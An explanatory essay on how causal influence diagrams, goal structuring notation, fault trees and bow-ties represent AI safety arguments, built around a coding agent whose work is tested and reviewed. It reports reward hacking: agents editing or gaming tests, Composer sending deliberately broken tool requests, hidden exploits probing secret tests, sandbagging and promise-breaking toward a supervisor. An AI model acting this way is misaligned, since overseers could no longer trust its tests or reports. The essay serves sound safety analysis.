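# What Diagrams Show and Hide in AI Safety Arguments

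## The four kinds of diagram and the example used to compare them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft, and AI developers have begun to write them for their most capable models. Such an argument can be long, so people often draw it, or draw the analysis of possible accidents that supports it. They use a notation, which is a set of symbols with rules for joining them and interpreting the result. Four notations recur in work on AI: causal influence diagrams (CIDs), goal structuring notation (GSN), fault trees and bow-tie diagrams. All four use shapes joined by lines, but the lines mean different things, and a failure that is easy to see in one diagram may be impossible to show in another.

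### Who writes and reviews a safety case

Safety cases entered formal use in the UK nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), they spread because of criticism of the older approach to assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport, which was to follow set design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave developers little reason to assess the safety of the whole system. A safety case requires the developer to convince readers who presume the system is unsafe.

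Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and they sketch one for a large AI model. The scope is a model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is a less than one in ten million chance per year that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event even if it tried, and the evidence includes test results and reports from outsiders who probed the model for dangerous abilities. Because the objective concerns an outcome, a developer who shows only that it ran the best available tests has not yet made a safety case. It must also explain why passing those tests means the risk is low enough.

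Usually the developer writes the case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) followed this pattern. Four authors wrote it, two others reviewed it internally, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed it from outside. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does not have "safety case" in its title but has much the same form. It makes eight numbered claims about misalignment (an AI system pursuing ends its developer did not intend), and several of them rest on numbered sub-claims.

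Outside reviewers work on very different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, using only the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but redacted nothing. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review with less contact with the developer. Six people spent about a day a week for three months on a published Google DeepMind case, which argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. The paper's reasons for using outside reviewers are that authors tend to favour evidence for what they already believe and that a developer has a stake in the answer.

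A reviewer's task is also narrower than deciding whether the system is safe. The reviewer judges whether the report adequately supports its conclusion, which may be true even if the support is inadequate. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which concerns an earlier report from February 2026, found the support inadequate.

### Why people draw the argument

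The usual argument for structure is that it makes hidden steps visible. Buhl and colleagues expect an explicit argument to expose gaps in reasoning, show what else fails when a safeguard stops working, and help people who disagree find the step they disagree about. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that critics accuse the cases of creating false assurance. Feakins and colleagues use the engineers' term "paper safety" for a safety case that has become a bureaucratic exercise in confirming what its writers had already decided.

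When AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, set out its plans for research on AI safety cases, it named GSN and a related notation called claims, arguments, evidence (CAE). It was unsure how much structure was appropriate, and expected most of the crucial details to depend on scientific debate about experiments. The benefits that Buhl and colleagues list don't show that an argument should be drawn, because they come from making it explicit, which numbered paragraphs can also do. Only experiments can settle whether a diagram helps a reviewer more than well-ordered text.

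### The coding agent example

Comparing the four notations fairly requires drawing the same system in each. The coding agent example is simple. A company gives an AI agent write access to its software. Someone assigns a task, such as fixing a bug in the payments page, and the agent edits the code. Automated tests run on the edited version. A human reviewer then looks at the change and the test results, and approves or rejects the change. Approved changes go out to customers. The company also trains the agent on these decisions. An approval counts as a reward, and training makes rewarded behaviour more common.

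In this arrangement, the reviewer sees the test results before deciding, so the human check partly depends on the automated one. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which developers sometimes took passing tests as evidence that unfamiliar agent-written code was correct. The tests are also software, so the agent may be able to edit them unless someone locks them. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) lists this possibility among the differences between coding agents and compilers, the older programs that translate code mechanically.

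The training loop resembles one that the company Cursor uses for its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains the model on the responses of users at work and can ship an improved version as often as every five hours. (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward.) Cursor's signal is broader than a reviewer's yes or no, but it has the same weakness, since it measures how people respond to the software, which is only a proxy for how good the software is.

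The coding agent example is simpler than much current practice. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote, and 45% called review capacity the main bottleneck in delivering software. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so the figures need some caution. Agents also run commands and read files as they work, and the effects may never appear in the code a reviewer sees. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers. Among those who checked most or all of the agent's code with care, 61% often let at least one kind of action through with little scrutiny. The example leaves out such actions and follows only the code change.

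A single bad change can do great damage. Barrett and colleagues cite a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows systems in July 2024, and an erroneous deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, which sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a change reached a privileged system and the ordinary controls failed to stop it, even though no skilled deception was involved.

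### Four questions about one system

Each notation suits a different question about the coding agent.

| Notation | Question | Where the drawing starts | What a line means |
|---|---|---|---|
| CID | What does the agent gain by influencing something? | The agent's choice of edit, and the approval it is scored on | One thing affects another, or the agent knows it when choosing |
| GSN | Why should anyone believe the claim? | The claim that released changes are acceptably safe | A claim rests on smaller claims or on evidence |
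| Fault tree | Which failures combine into an accident? | The unwanted event, a harmful change reaching customers | A failure contributes to the event above it, alone or jointly with others |
| Bow-tie | What stands between a threat and its harm? | The same unwanted event, placed in the middle | A path from a threat to the event, or from the event to a consequence, with safeguards along it |

The four kinds of diagram address different questions, so each represents the automated tests differently. In a CID, the test result is something the agent can affect and may benefit from affecting. In GSN, it is evidence for a claim. In a fault tree, the possibility that the tests miss a fault is recorded. In a bow-tie, the tests are a barrier, a safeguard on the line between a threat and the event. A reviewer who sees only the GSN diagram learns what the test results are meant to prove, but may have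 to look elsewhere to learn that the agent has a reason to tamper with them.

The notations also do different jobs in an assessment. GSN and CAE are for drawing the safety case itself. Fault trees and bow-ties belong to the risk analysis that should come before the case and supply its contents, and CIDs are for reasoning about an agent's incentives. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, list earlier AI studies that used some of these methods. Studies from 2017 applied fault trees and influence diagrams, the wider family that includes CIDs, to scenarios in which a superintelligent AI takes over, and a 2022 study used a bow-tie to analyse the release of a harmful AI system. Koessler and Schuett recommended bow-ties to AI companies because the method is simple and directs attention to safeguards. They thought fault trees alone might be too simple for catastrophic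 risks, which involve political and economic interactions as well as broken parts. The interviewers in *The Perils of Agency* (2026) gave developers of AI agents only a few sentences of instruction, then asked them to put one risk in the centre of a bow-tie and fill in its causes, consequences and controls.

### Three ways a failure stays hidden

When a failure does not show up in a review, the fault may lie with the notation, the author or the reader.

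Sometimes the notation cannot express the failure. A notation expresses a failure only if one of its symbols or rules represents it, so that a reader who follows the rules, or a program that calculates from the drawing, reaches a different result when the failure is present. Describing the failure in a box is not enough, because an author can type any sentence there. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) raise this kind of objection to fault trees and bow-ties in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They set both aside when analysing a coding agent at work inside a generic AI company, arguing that both trace accidents to the failure of individual parts and assume an identifiable triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

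Other failures could have been drawn, but the author left them out. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether the DeepMind case was meant to cover harm from plain mistakes, or from human misuse combined with scheming. CAE allows an author to add a claim about either. Similarly, an analyst could easily include the commands that a coding agent runs along the way in a fault tree, but might also forget them.

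Readers may also miss a failure that the diagram shows. A diagram of the coding agent example might correctly include a line from the test results to the reviewer, and a hurried reader might still count the tests and the reviewer as two independent checks. Wu and colleagues cite research on permission prompts, the on-screen requests for a user's consent, which found that people can see a request without understanding it and that they pay less attention to a warning the more often it appears. Because this research was on prompts, it is only a reason to suspect that the same happens with diagrams.

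These problems have different remedies. A better layout may help readers who overlook a line, but it cannot add a hazard that the author left out. A more diligent author can do little if the notation lacks the necessary symbol.

### Eight failure modes

A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system, or the safeguards around it, can go wrong. These eight form a checklist for testing each notation:

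1. Influence over one's own scoring: the agent can change what produces its score, for instance by editing a test or swaying the reviewer.
2. A learned goal that differs from the drawn objective: training leaves the agent pursuing something other than the objective in the diagram.
3. Sandbagging: a model deliberately underperforms on a test of its abilities.
4. Common-cause failure: several safeguards fail for one shared reason.
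5. Slow weakening of a safeguard: a safeguard stays in place but catches less and less.
6. Several agents acting together: agents jointly cause a harm, or defeat a safeguard, that none of them would manage alone.
7. Harm although every part works as specified: the damage comes from how the parts interact.
8. A hazard nobody listed: a source of harm is missing from the analysis on which the diagram rests.

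Composer is a real case of a model influencing its own scoring. Cursor's training process discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to use a tool, such as a command that reads a file. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to send a deliberately broken request on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken requests as failures. A wrongly learned goal is harder to catch because the scoring can work exactly as designed. An agent that aims to produce sound software and one that aims to please one reviewer may get the same approvals for months, and behave differently only when the reviewer changes.

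Sandbagging matters in the example if the company uses ability tests to decide how closely to supervise the agent, because the agent could then get looser supervision by scoring poorly. In the 2026 report, Anthropic has a separate sub-claim for one form of sandbagging, "diffuse sandbagging".

Common-cause failure can occur when the same model writes both the code and the tests. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) warns that the two may then share the same assumptions or errors. If the agent has misread the task, it may write a test that confirms the misreading, and a reviewer who trusts the passing test repeats the mistake. The same trust can start a slow weakening. *The End of Code Review* (2026) contends that human approval of agent-written code becomes a formality, because the code looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too much effort. This observation does not justify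 the paper's call to give up human review altogether, but the mechanism is plausible and would leave every box in a diagram in place.

Carlucci and colleagues give an example of harm that occurs without any part failing. In their model of an AI company, built from public documents, monitoring can lag about 30 minutes behind an agent that acts much faster. The monitor may raise its alarm on schedule and the staff may respond as instructed, but the response still comes too late.

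The last item on the list is hard to show in any notation, because nobody can draw a hazard they have not thought of. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that safety cases in aviation and nuclear engineering rely on known failure modes and well-specified boundaries, and that AI systems whose abilities emerge unpredictably from training have neither. An author can still state the assumption openly, which at least gives reviewers a specific claim to challenge. Anthropic's report does this in its seventh claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient".

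## Causal influence diagrams and what an agent gains by influencing things

A causal influence diagram (CID) shows what an agent knows when it acts, what its action can affect, and which outcome counts as its score. Influence diagrams were first used to help people make hard decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to predict the behaviour of machine learning systems. An analyst who knows what affects what, but none of the probabilities, can use the arrows to work out which things an agent could benefit from observing or influencing.

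### Nodes, links and functions

A CID is a directed graph in which no path along the arrows leads back to its start. Chance nodes, usually circles, stand for facts about the environment. Decision nodes, usually squares, stand for the agent's choices, and utility nodes, usually diamonds, stand for the quantities the agent tries to maximise. An arrow into a chance or utility node represents a causal effect on that node. An arrow into a decision node, often dotted, is an information link, which means that the agent knows the value of the node it comes from when it chooses.

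The diagram alone contains no quantities. To add them, Everitt and colleagues attach a function to every chance and utility node. The function determines the node's value from its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and a random input that represents everything the diagram leaves out. The result is a structural causal influence model (SCIM). The agent supplies the decision node's function, called a policy, which turns what the agent observes into a choice. An optimal policy maximizes expected utility. Once the policy is set, the analyst can calculate the effect of changing any part of the model. Many SCIMs fit one diagram, because the arrows specify only which values may depend on which.

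### Four incentives and the tests for them

Some of the things an agent observes are useless to it. An observation is "nonrequisite" if, given the decision and everything else the agent observes, it carries no further information about any utility that the decision can affect. The check for this is d-separation, a standard rule for tracing information through a causal graph. Information flows along a chain of arrows, or between two effects of one cause, unless the node in the middle is already known. Information flows between two causes of one effect only if the effect is known. For example, good code and lax tests can both lead to a pass. Learning that the tests are lax doesn't change how likely the code is to be good unless one also knows that the code passed, in which case the pass becomes weaker evidence that the code is good.

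Everitt and colleagues delete the information links from all nonrequisite observations and call the result the diagram's minimal reduction. They use it in two of their four tests.

| Incentive | Definition | Test on the diagram (single decision) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information for X | The agent can reach a higher expected utility if it observes X before deciding | X is not downstream of the decision, and would be a requisite observation if the author added a link from X to the decision |
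| Response incentive on X | Under every optimal policy, some change to X would change the decision | The minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision |
| Value of control for X | The agent could reach a higher expected utility if it also chose how X behaves | The minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node |
| Instrumental control incentive on X | Under every optimal policy, expected utility would change if X alone took the value that some other decision would have given it | The diagram has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node |

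One of their examples is a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In this invented case, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the student's education and therefore the grade, and gender affects nothing. Gender is therefore a nonrequisite observation, and the system has no incentive to respond to it. The system never observes race, but the diagram still allows a response incentive on race because a path runs from race through the school to the prediction. Withholding the school from the system removes that path.

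Everitt and colleagues proved that all four tests are sound and complete. A test is sound if, whenever it finds no incentive, no choice of functions on that diagram can produce one. It is complete if, whenever it finds an incentive, at least one choice of functions produces it. In that case, the diagram "admits" the incentive. Completeness means that no test using the arrows alone can be more precise, but finding an incentive this way doesn't establish that the real system has it. For example, if company procedure requires the reviewer to consider the test results, an author will draw an arrow from the results to the reviewer. But if the reviewer ignores the results in practice, the agent has nothing to gain from them, even if the diagram admits an incentive.

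### Editing the tests

For the coding agent, let D be the change it submits, Q the quality of the resulting software, T the test result, A the reviewer's approval and R the reward. D is the decision and R the utility. The simplest diagram is a chain:

D → Q → T → A → R

Every node after D lies on a path from the decision to the utility, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on each one. The company wants the incentive on Q because the agent can gain by writing better software. The incentive on T is ambiguous because the agent can raise T either by doing good work or by editing the tests, and the criterion does not distinguish between the two.

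If the agent can edit the tests, the chain is also wrong. Its only route from D to T runs through Q, which implies that the agent can affect the test result only through the quality of its work. Adding an arrow straight from D to T would correct this, but it would not change the list of nodes with an incentive, so a reviewer who looked only at that list would learn nothing from the correction.

The problem becomes visible when the diagram includes a node C for the test code, with arrows D → C and C → T. C then lies on the path D → C → T → A → R, so it meets the criterion. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that honest code passes four times in five, code submitted with rewritten tests always passes, the reviewer approves whatever passes, and an approval is worth 1. Every optimal policy then rewrites the tests and earns an expected reward of 1. If the test code is restored to what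 an honest change would have left in place, with everything else about that policy held fixed, the expected reward falls to 0.8. Because the two figures differ, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the test code.

The company can remove this incentive by locking the test code. This removes the arrow D → C, so no path leads from the decision to C, and soundness guarantees that no choice of functions will bring the incentive back as long as the lock holds. C still has value of control, because the path C → T → A → R remains, so the agent would gain by getting round the lock. C also has value of information, since an agent that can read the tests may be able to fit its code to them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a case from METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model hid exploits in its intermediate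 submissions to reveal information about a hidden set of tests.

Fitting code to the tests exposes another gap in the diagram. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, point out that a coding agent can write a program that recognises the expected test cases and returns the right answer to each. The program passes without solving the problem, and locking the tests doesn't prevent this. The diagram needs the direct arrow from D to T after all to represent this case.

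Nothing in the method prompts an author to add C or that extra arrow. The criteria apply to the diagram as drawn, so an author who doesn't think of the test code as something the agent can change will miss the tampering. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks*, a 2019 comparison of training schemes, acknowledges that authors have considerable freedom in choosing which variables to draw and whether to merge or split them.

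Harm to customers shows a different limit. A node H for that harm would have an arrow from Q but none to R, because the agent's reward depends on approval alone. There is correctly no instrumental control incentive on H, since the agent gains nothing by harming customers or by protecting them. The criterion deliberately leaves out side effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) also excludes them from what an agent intends, because an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if that outcome lies on a path from its decision to its utility. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) added a separate concept, the impact incentive, which covers an agent's influence on something whether that influence is useful to the agent or a by-product.

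### What a missing arrow claims

A missing arrow makes a stronger claim than a drawn one. An author who leaves out D → C is claiming that nothing the agent submits can ever change the test code, while drawing the arrow only allows that such an effect is possible. Any conclusion that the agent has no incentive to tamper depends on the stronger claim, so a reviewer should spend more time on the missing arrows than on the drawn ones. For the locked tests, the reviewer should ask, for example, who can change the file permissions and whether the agent can alter a configuration file that selects which tests run.

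The arrows also don't show size, so a diagram looks the same whether an incentive is worth a lot to the agent or almost nothing. Carey regards this as an important limitation, since many safety questions depend on exactly how one variable responds to another. For instance, an agent with an incentive to respond to a shutdown command might shut down or block the command. Everitt and colleagues also concede that whoever draws the diagram must know the causal relationships in advance, and that CIDs struggle with relationships that change over time. They think the need for causal knowledge is less of a problem than it sounds, because many of the relationships follow from the designers' own choices. This is true of the coding agent's reward, which the company defined, but less true of the arrow from test results to approval, which depends on how reviewers behave.

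### From comparing training schemes to changing them

Early work on CIDs used them mostly for comparison. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, gave preliminary versions of two of the criteria, under the names "observation incentive" and "intervention incentive". *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) used this one notation to redraw the main proposals for training advanced AI safely.

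Two of these proposals sound similar in prose, but their diagrams have different arrows. In reward modelling, an agent learns what to aim for from human feedback, and that feedback affects the reward the agent receives. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and an agent act in a shared environment, and only the human knows what the rewards are. The human's actions affect the state of the world, and the agent observes those actions but never sees its reward.

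The comparison also covered systems that answer questions. A system rewarded for predicting share prices accurately could predict that a company's shares will soon be worthless. If enough traders trust the prediction, the company may collapse, which would earn the system full reward. In the diagram, a path runs from the answer through the state of the world to the reward. A proposed remedy, the counterfactual oracle, bases the reward on what would have happened if nobody had read the answer. The actual state of the world then has no influence on the reward, so the system has no incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions.

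Later researchers used the criteria to design training methods. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes how to train an agent so that it has no instrumental control incentive over some delicate part of its environment, even though the incentive is still present in the environment. The method rewards only those effects of an action that travel along approved paths, and lets every other variable take its natural course. For the coding agent, this could mean scoring each change against a saved copy of the original tests. The agent might still be able to edit the live tests, but it would gain nothing by doing so. This is easy because the company knows what the untouched tests look like. A company that wants its recommender system not to shift users' preferences needs to know how those preferences would have developed anyway, and Carey notes that such data can be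 expensive. He reports that the method reduced the shift in a toy model, but that few researchers have used incentive concepts in practice.

Farquhar and colleagues' experiment is the most relevant because their agent writes its own tests. They start from a theorem about agents that act in several steps. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, such an agent has an instrumental control incentive on every later state and reward, so it can gain by using an early step to make a later reward easier to obtain. Their method, MONA, optimises each step only for its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. By the theorem, a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards.

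In the experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The researchers rewarded tests for being valid and correct, but not for being thorough. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass, for example by giving them all the same expected output. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but did better on the separate tests. This is good evidence that a change suggested by a CID can alter behaviour in the intended way. However, the setting was artificial. The task had only two steps, and the prompt described the model as a bad programmer so that training would have room to improve it.

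The same diagram also helps to explain some of MONA's limits. The agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval at the current step, for example by making poor work look promising. In a separate experiment on loan applications, approval was based on how a frozen copy of the model went on to perform, instead of on an overseer's judgement. The model learned to exploit the frozen copy because the reward again depended on outcomes.

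More recently, *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) describes an agent built on a language model that draws a CID of its task, uses the diagram to choose its actions, and revises it as it learns more. Outsiders can check the diagram, but it may still be missing a node, since an agent can overlook one as easily as a human author can.

### When one part of the system adapts to another

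A diagram with all the right nodes and arrows can still support two opposite conclusions. Everitt and colleagues discuss a recommender system that chooses posts to maximise clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, and the opinions influence the clicks, so the system may gain by making opinions more extreme and therefore more predictable. They propose rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. The incentive to influence opinions then disappears, because there is no path from the influenced opinions to the predicted clicks.

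Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that this depends on where the predictions come from. If engineers train the click predictor on records of past users, the way recommended posts shifted those users' opinions has already shaped the predictor, and through it the system's policy. The system still steers opinions, although its diagram is identical to that of a system that doesn't. Everitt and colleagues had warned that the predictor must not reflect the effects of earlier posts, but a CID has no symbol for that condition.

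Kenton and colleagues responded with mechanised causal graphs. These pair each ordinary node with a mechanism node, which represents the rule that sets its value. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy, and the mechanism of the approval node A is the standard that the reviewer applies. Arrows between mechanisms show which rules change in response to which others. In the paper's introductory example, a mouse on an icy floor can go left or right, but slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, the mouse changes its policy. An arrow therefore runs from the mechanism for the cheese's location to the mechanism for the mouse's decision.

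This leads to a definition of an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A thermostat doesn't qualify, because it would follow the same rule even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Most trained AI policies don't qualify either once training has ended and the policy no longer changes, but the training process and the policy together do. On this view, the D in the coding agent's diagram belongs to the whole system that produces and updates the agent, not to the version now in use.

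The definition matters because an author who puts the decision in the wrong place will misidentify the incentives. In a common reinforcement learning design, a component called the critic scores the possible actions and another, the actor, picks the one with the best score. An author who draws the critic as the only agent and applies the criterion will find no incentive to control the state of the world or the reward, although the system as a whole is plainly trying to influence both. The incentive appears when the author draws the two components as a single agent. Kenton and colleagues give procedures for finding the decisions and utilities by experiment, but the results are guaranteed to be correct only under strong assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to each change.

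They also say that the ordinary criteria are reliable only when no arrow enters the mechanism of a node that isn't a decision. The coding agent could easily break this condition. If a reviewer becomes less strict as the agent builds up a good record, the reviewer's standard depends on the agent's policy, and an arrow enters the mechanism of A. Analysts can sometimes handle several decision-makers by holding all but one fixed. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for a research group that develops these methods, warn that this isn't always appropriate, because policies adapt. Holding the reviewer fixed would remove the change in strictness that a safety analyst needs to study.

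### The drawn reward and the learned goal

All four criteria assume an agent that optimally pursues the utility drawn in the diagram. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks* describes this utility as "a kind of fiction", because an agent whose training has ended no longer receives any reward. The paper's defence is that the agent still acts as if it were maximising the reward it had in training. Whether that is true depends on what the agent learned, which its record of approvals may not reveal. The diagram's single utility node shows only what the company rewarded.

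*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses CIDs to show that this gap can be impossible to close by feedback alone. In one example, an AI answers questions about the weather, and its developers can check its answers about temperature against measurements but have none for sunshine. One agent might report its honest beliefs about everything, while another might give whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. If the developers' judgements are always right during training, both agents earn the same reward. The paper proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even when all the feedback is correct. The theorem does not show how often training goes wrong in practice.

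Højmark and colleagues tested what some real models had learned to aim at. They used four checkpoints, or versions saved at different stages, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. A model that does whatever its grader rewards and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what the models believed by fine-tuning copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and transcripts. One copy might learn that the grader rewards single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones, and another copy would learn the reverse. If each copy then used the quotation marks it believed the grader rewarded, the model was sensitive to what the grader rewards.

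Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints sided with the grader more often as training went on. The increase was clear on short programming tasks, but results were mixed on some of the other tasks. The checkpoints' choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as users against leadership.

Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when those beliefs were reversed. The early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

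The researchers also examined two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks with unit tests as the only source of reward. Both had learned to cheat by modifying the test files, the behaviour that node C represents. On short Python tasks, this training increased one model's average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points, and the other's from 2 to 15.

These results support drawing reward as the utility for some models, and they show that its fit can change during training. A diagram with R as the goal describes the late o3 checkpoint much better than the early one. The evidence for this change comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short tasks, and the fine-tuning may have altered the models in unintended ways. The researchers checked their method on three models that they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified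 the right party, although a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations.

The experiment changed the models' behaviour by changing what they believed about the grader, while the actual rewards stayed the same. An accurate CID of the company's reward system may therefore give wrong predictions about an agent that is mistaken about how that system works. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) classes CID analysis as descriptive and similarly argues that an incentive affects behaviour only if it enters the agent's own decision problem. To use a CID as evidence about a particular coding agent, a developer would need to measure what that agent responds to and measure it again after further training, which is demanding for a company that retrains its agent as often as Cursor does.

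## Goal structuring notation and how claims rest on evidence

A developer that has measured what its coding agent responds to must still explain why those measurements show that the released software is safe. Goal structuring notation (GSN) is a way to diagram that explanation. The diagram starts with the claim the developer wants readers to accept and breaks it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. GSN originated at the University of York in the early 1990s and draws heavily on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of how arguments work. It is now common in high-risk industries. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

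### Symbols, arrows and rules

A volunteer working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) maintains the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard*, which defines the notation and is currently at version 3 (2021). The core notation has six kinds of element, plus a mark for unfinished work.

| Element | Shape | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, written as a full sentence |
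| Strategy | Parallelogram | A description of the reasoning that links a goal to the smaller goals beneath it |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence |
| Context | Rounded box | Information that readers need to interpret a goal or strategy, such as a definition |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves without support |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The author's reason for a goal or strategy |
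| Undeveloped mark | Hollow diamond under a goal or strategy | A sign that the author has not developed this line of argument |

Two kinds of arrow join the elements. A SupportedBy arrow has a solid head and runs from a goal to whatever supports it, so it points down the page from the conclusion towards the evidence. An InContextOf arrow has a hollow head and runs from a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification. No chain of arrows may lead back to its start, because a claim would then support itself.

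As SCSC defines the solid arrow, someone who draws arrows from goal G1 to goals G2 and G3 is asserting that G2 and G3, if both true, are sufficient to establish G1. Drawing an arrow from a goal to a solution likewise means asserting that the evidence is sufficient to establish the goal. A strategy placed between goals describes the reasoning step but adds no claim. An assumption attached to a goal or strategy applies to the whole argument beneath it, while a justification applies only to the goal or strategy itself.

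SCSC's advice to reviewers is looser. It describes safety arguments as generally inductive, meaning that true premises make the conclusion probable without proving it. *CoDefeater* (2024), a study of automated help with such arguments, describes them the same way. So a solid arrow records only the author's assertion that the support is sufficient, and the reviewer has to judge whether it is.

Claims, arguments, evidence (CAE) serves the same purpose as GSN with fewer symbols. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses CAE instead of GSN to be easier for readers new to such diagrams. CAE claims correspond to GSN goals, and CAE evidence to GSN solutions. An argument node between a claim and its sub-claims explains how they support it, often by decomposition or substitution. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as cyber risk into the risk from each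 type of attack. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar, so that "the model is bad at finding security flaws" becomes "the model failed a set of flaw-finding exercises". Decomposition works only if the parts cover the whole, and substitution only if the exercises resemble real work. A side-claim attached to the argument node states this condition, and can be supported with evidence or left as an assumption.

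### A GSN argument for the coding agent

A small GSN argument for the coding agent might have 13 elements. Hollow arrows run from G1 to C1, and from S1 to C2 and A1. The last column lists the solid arrows.

| Label | Element | Text | Solid arrows to |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | Agent-written changes that reach customers are acceptably safe | S1 |
| C1 | Context | The company's definition of "acceptably safe" | |
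| S1 | Strategy | Argument over each hazard in the hazard list | G2, G3, G4, G5 |
| C2 | Context | The hazard list | |
| A1 | Assumption | The hazard list includes every credible hazard | |
| G2 | Goal | The release process stops changes that would break payments | Sn1, Sn2 |
| G3 | Goal | The agent cannot edit the tests that judge its work | Sn3 |
| G4 | Goal | The agent lacks the ability to hide harmful code from the reviewer | Sn4 |
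| G5 | Goal | The release process stops changes that would leak customer data | None (undeveloped mark) |
| Sn1 | Solution | Automated test results | |
| Sn2 | Solution | Record of the reviewer's decisions | |
| Sn3 | Solution | File permissions for the test code | |
| Sn4 | Solution | Results of a test of the agent's ability to hide harmful code | |

Some weaknesses are easy to find in this drawing. The diamond under G5 means that the company has recognised data leaks as a hazard but has not yet argued that it controls them. In a long written report, a few paragraphs about the importance of privacy could hide the same gap. The company's argument also relies on A1, which the company has not shown to be true. A reviewer can trace each item of evidence upwards to see what depends on it. If the file permissions do not protect the test settings, G3 loses its only support, and G1 depends on G3.

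The arrow from G2 to Sn1 is also suspect. Test results show that certain changes passed certain tests, whereas G2 is about every change that would break payments, including changes the agent has not written yet. SCSC lists jumps like this among the common errors. Its example is a goal that a plant has met its requirement for several layers of defence, supported only by a solution that reads "Plant design". The remedy is to add intermediate goals. For G2, these could be that the tests cover every way a customer can pay, that they catch faults engineers plant on purpose, and that the tests which ran were the ones the company wrote. A list of passes supports none of these goals, so the company would need a coverage report, a trial with planted faults and a log of which tests ran.

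### What the same drawing leaves out

A solid arrow doesn't show how strongly the evidence supports a claim. The arrow from G2 to Sn1 looks the same whether the company ran ten tests or ten thousand. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* sorts evidence into seven families, including empirical results, expert opinion and formal proof. Labelling each solution with its family would show readers what kind of evidence it is, but a weak experiment and a strong one would still have the same label.

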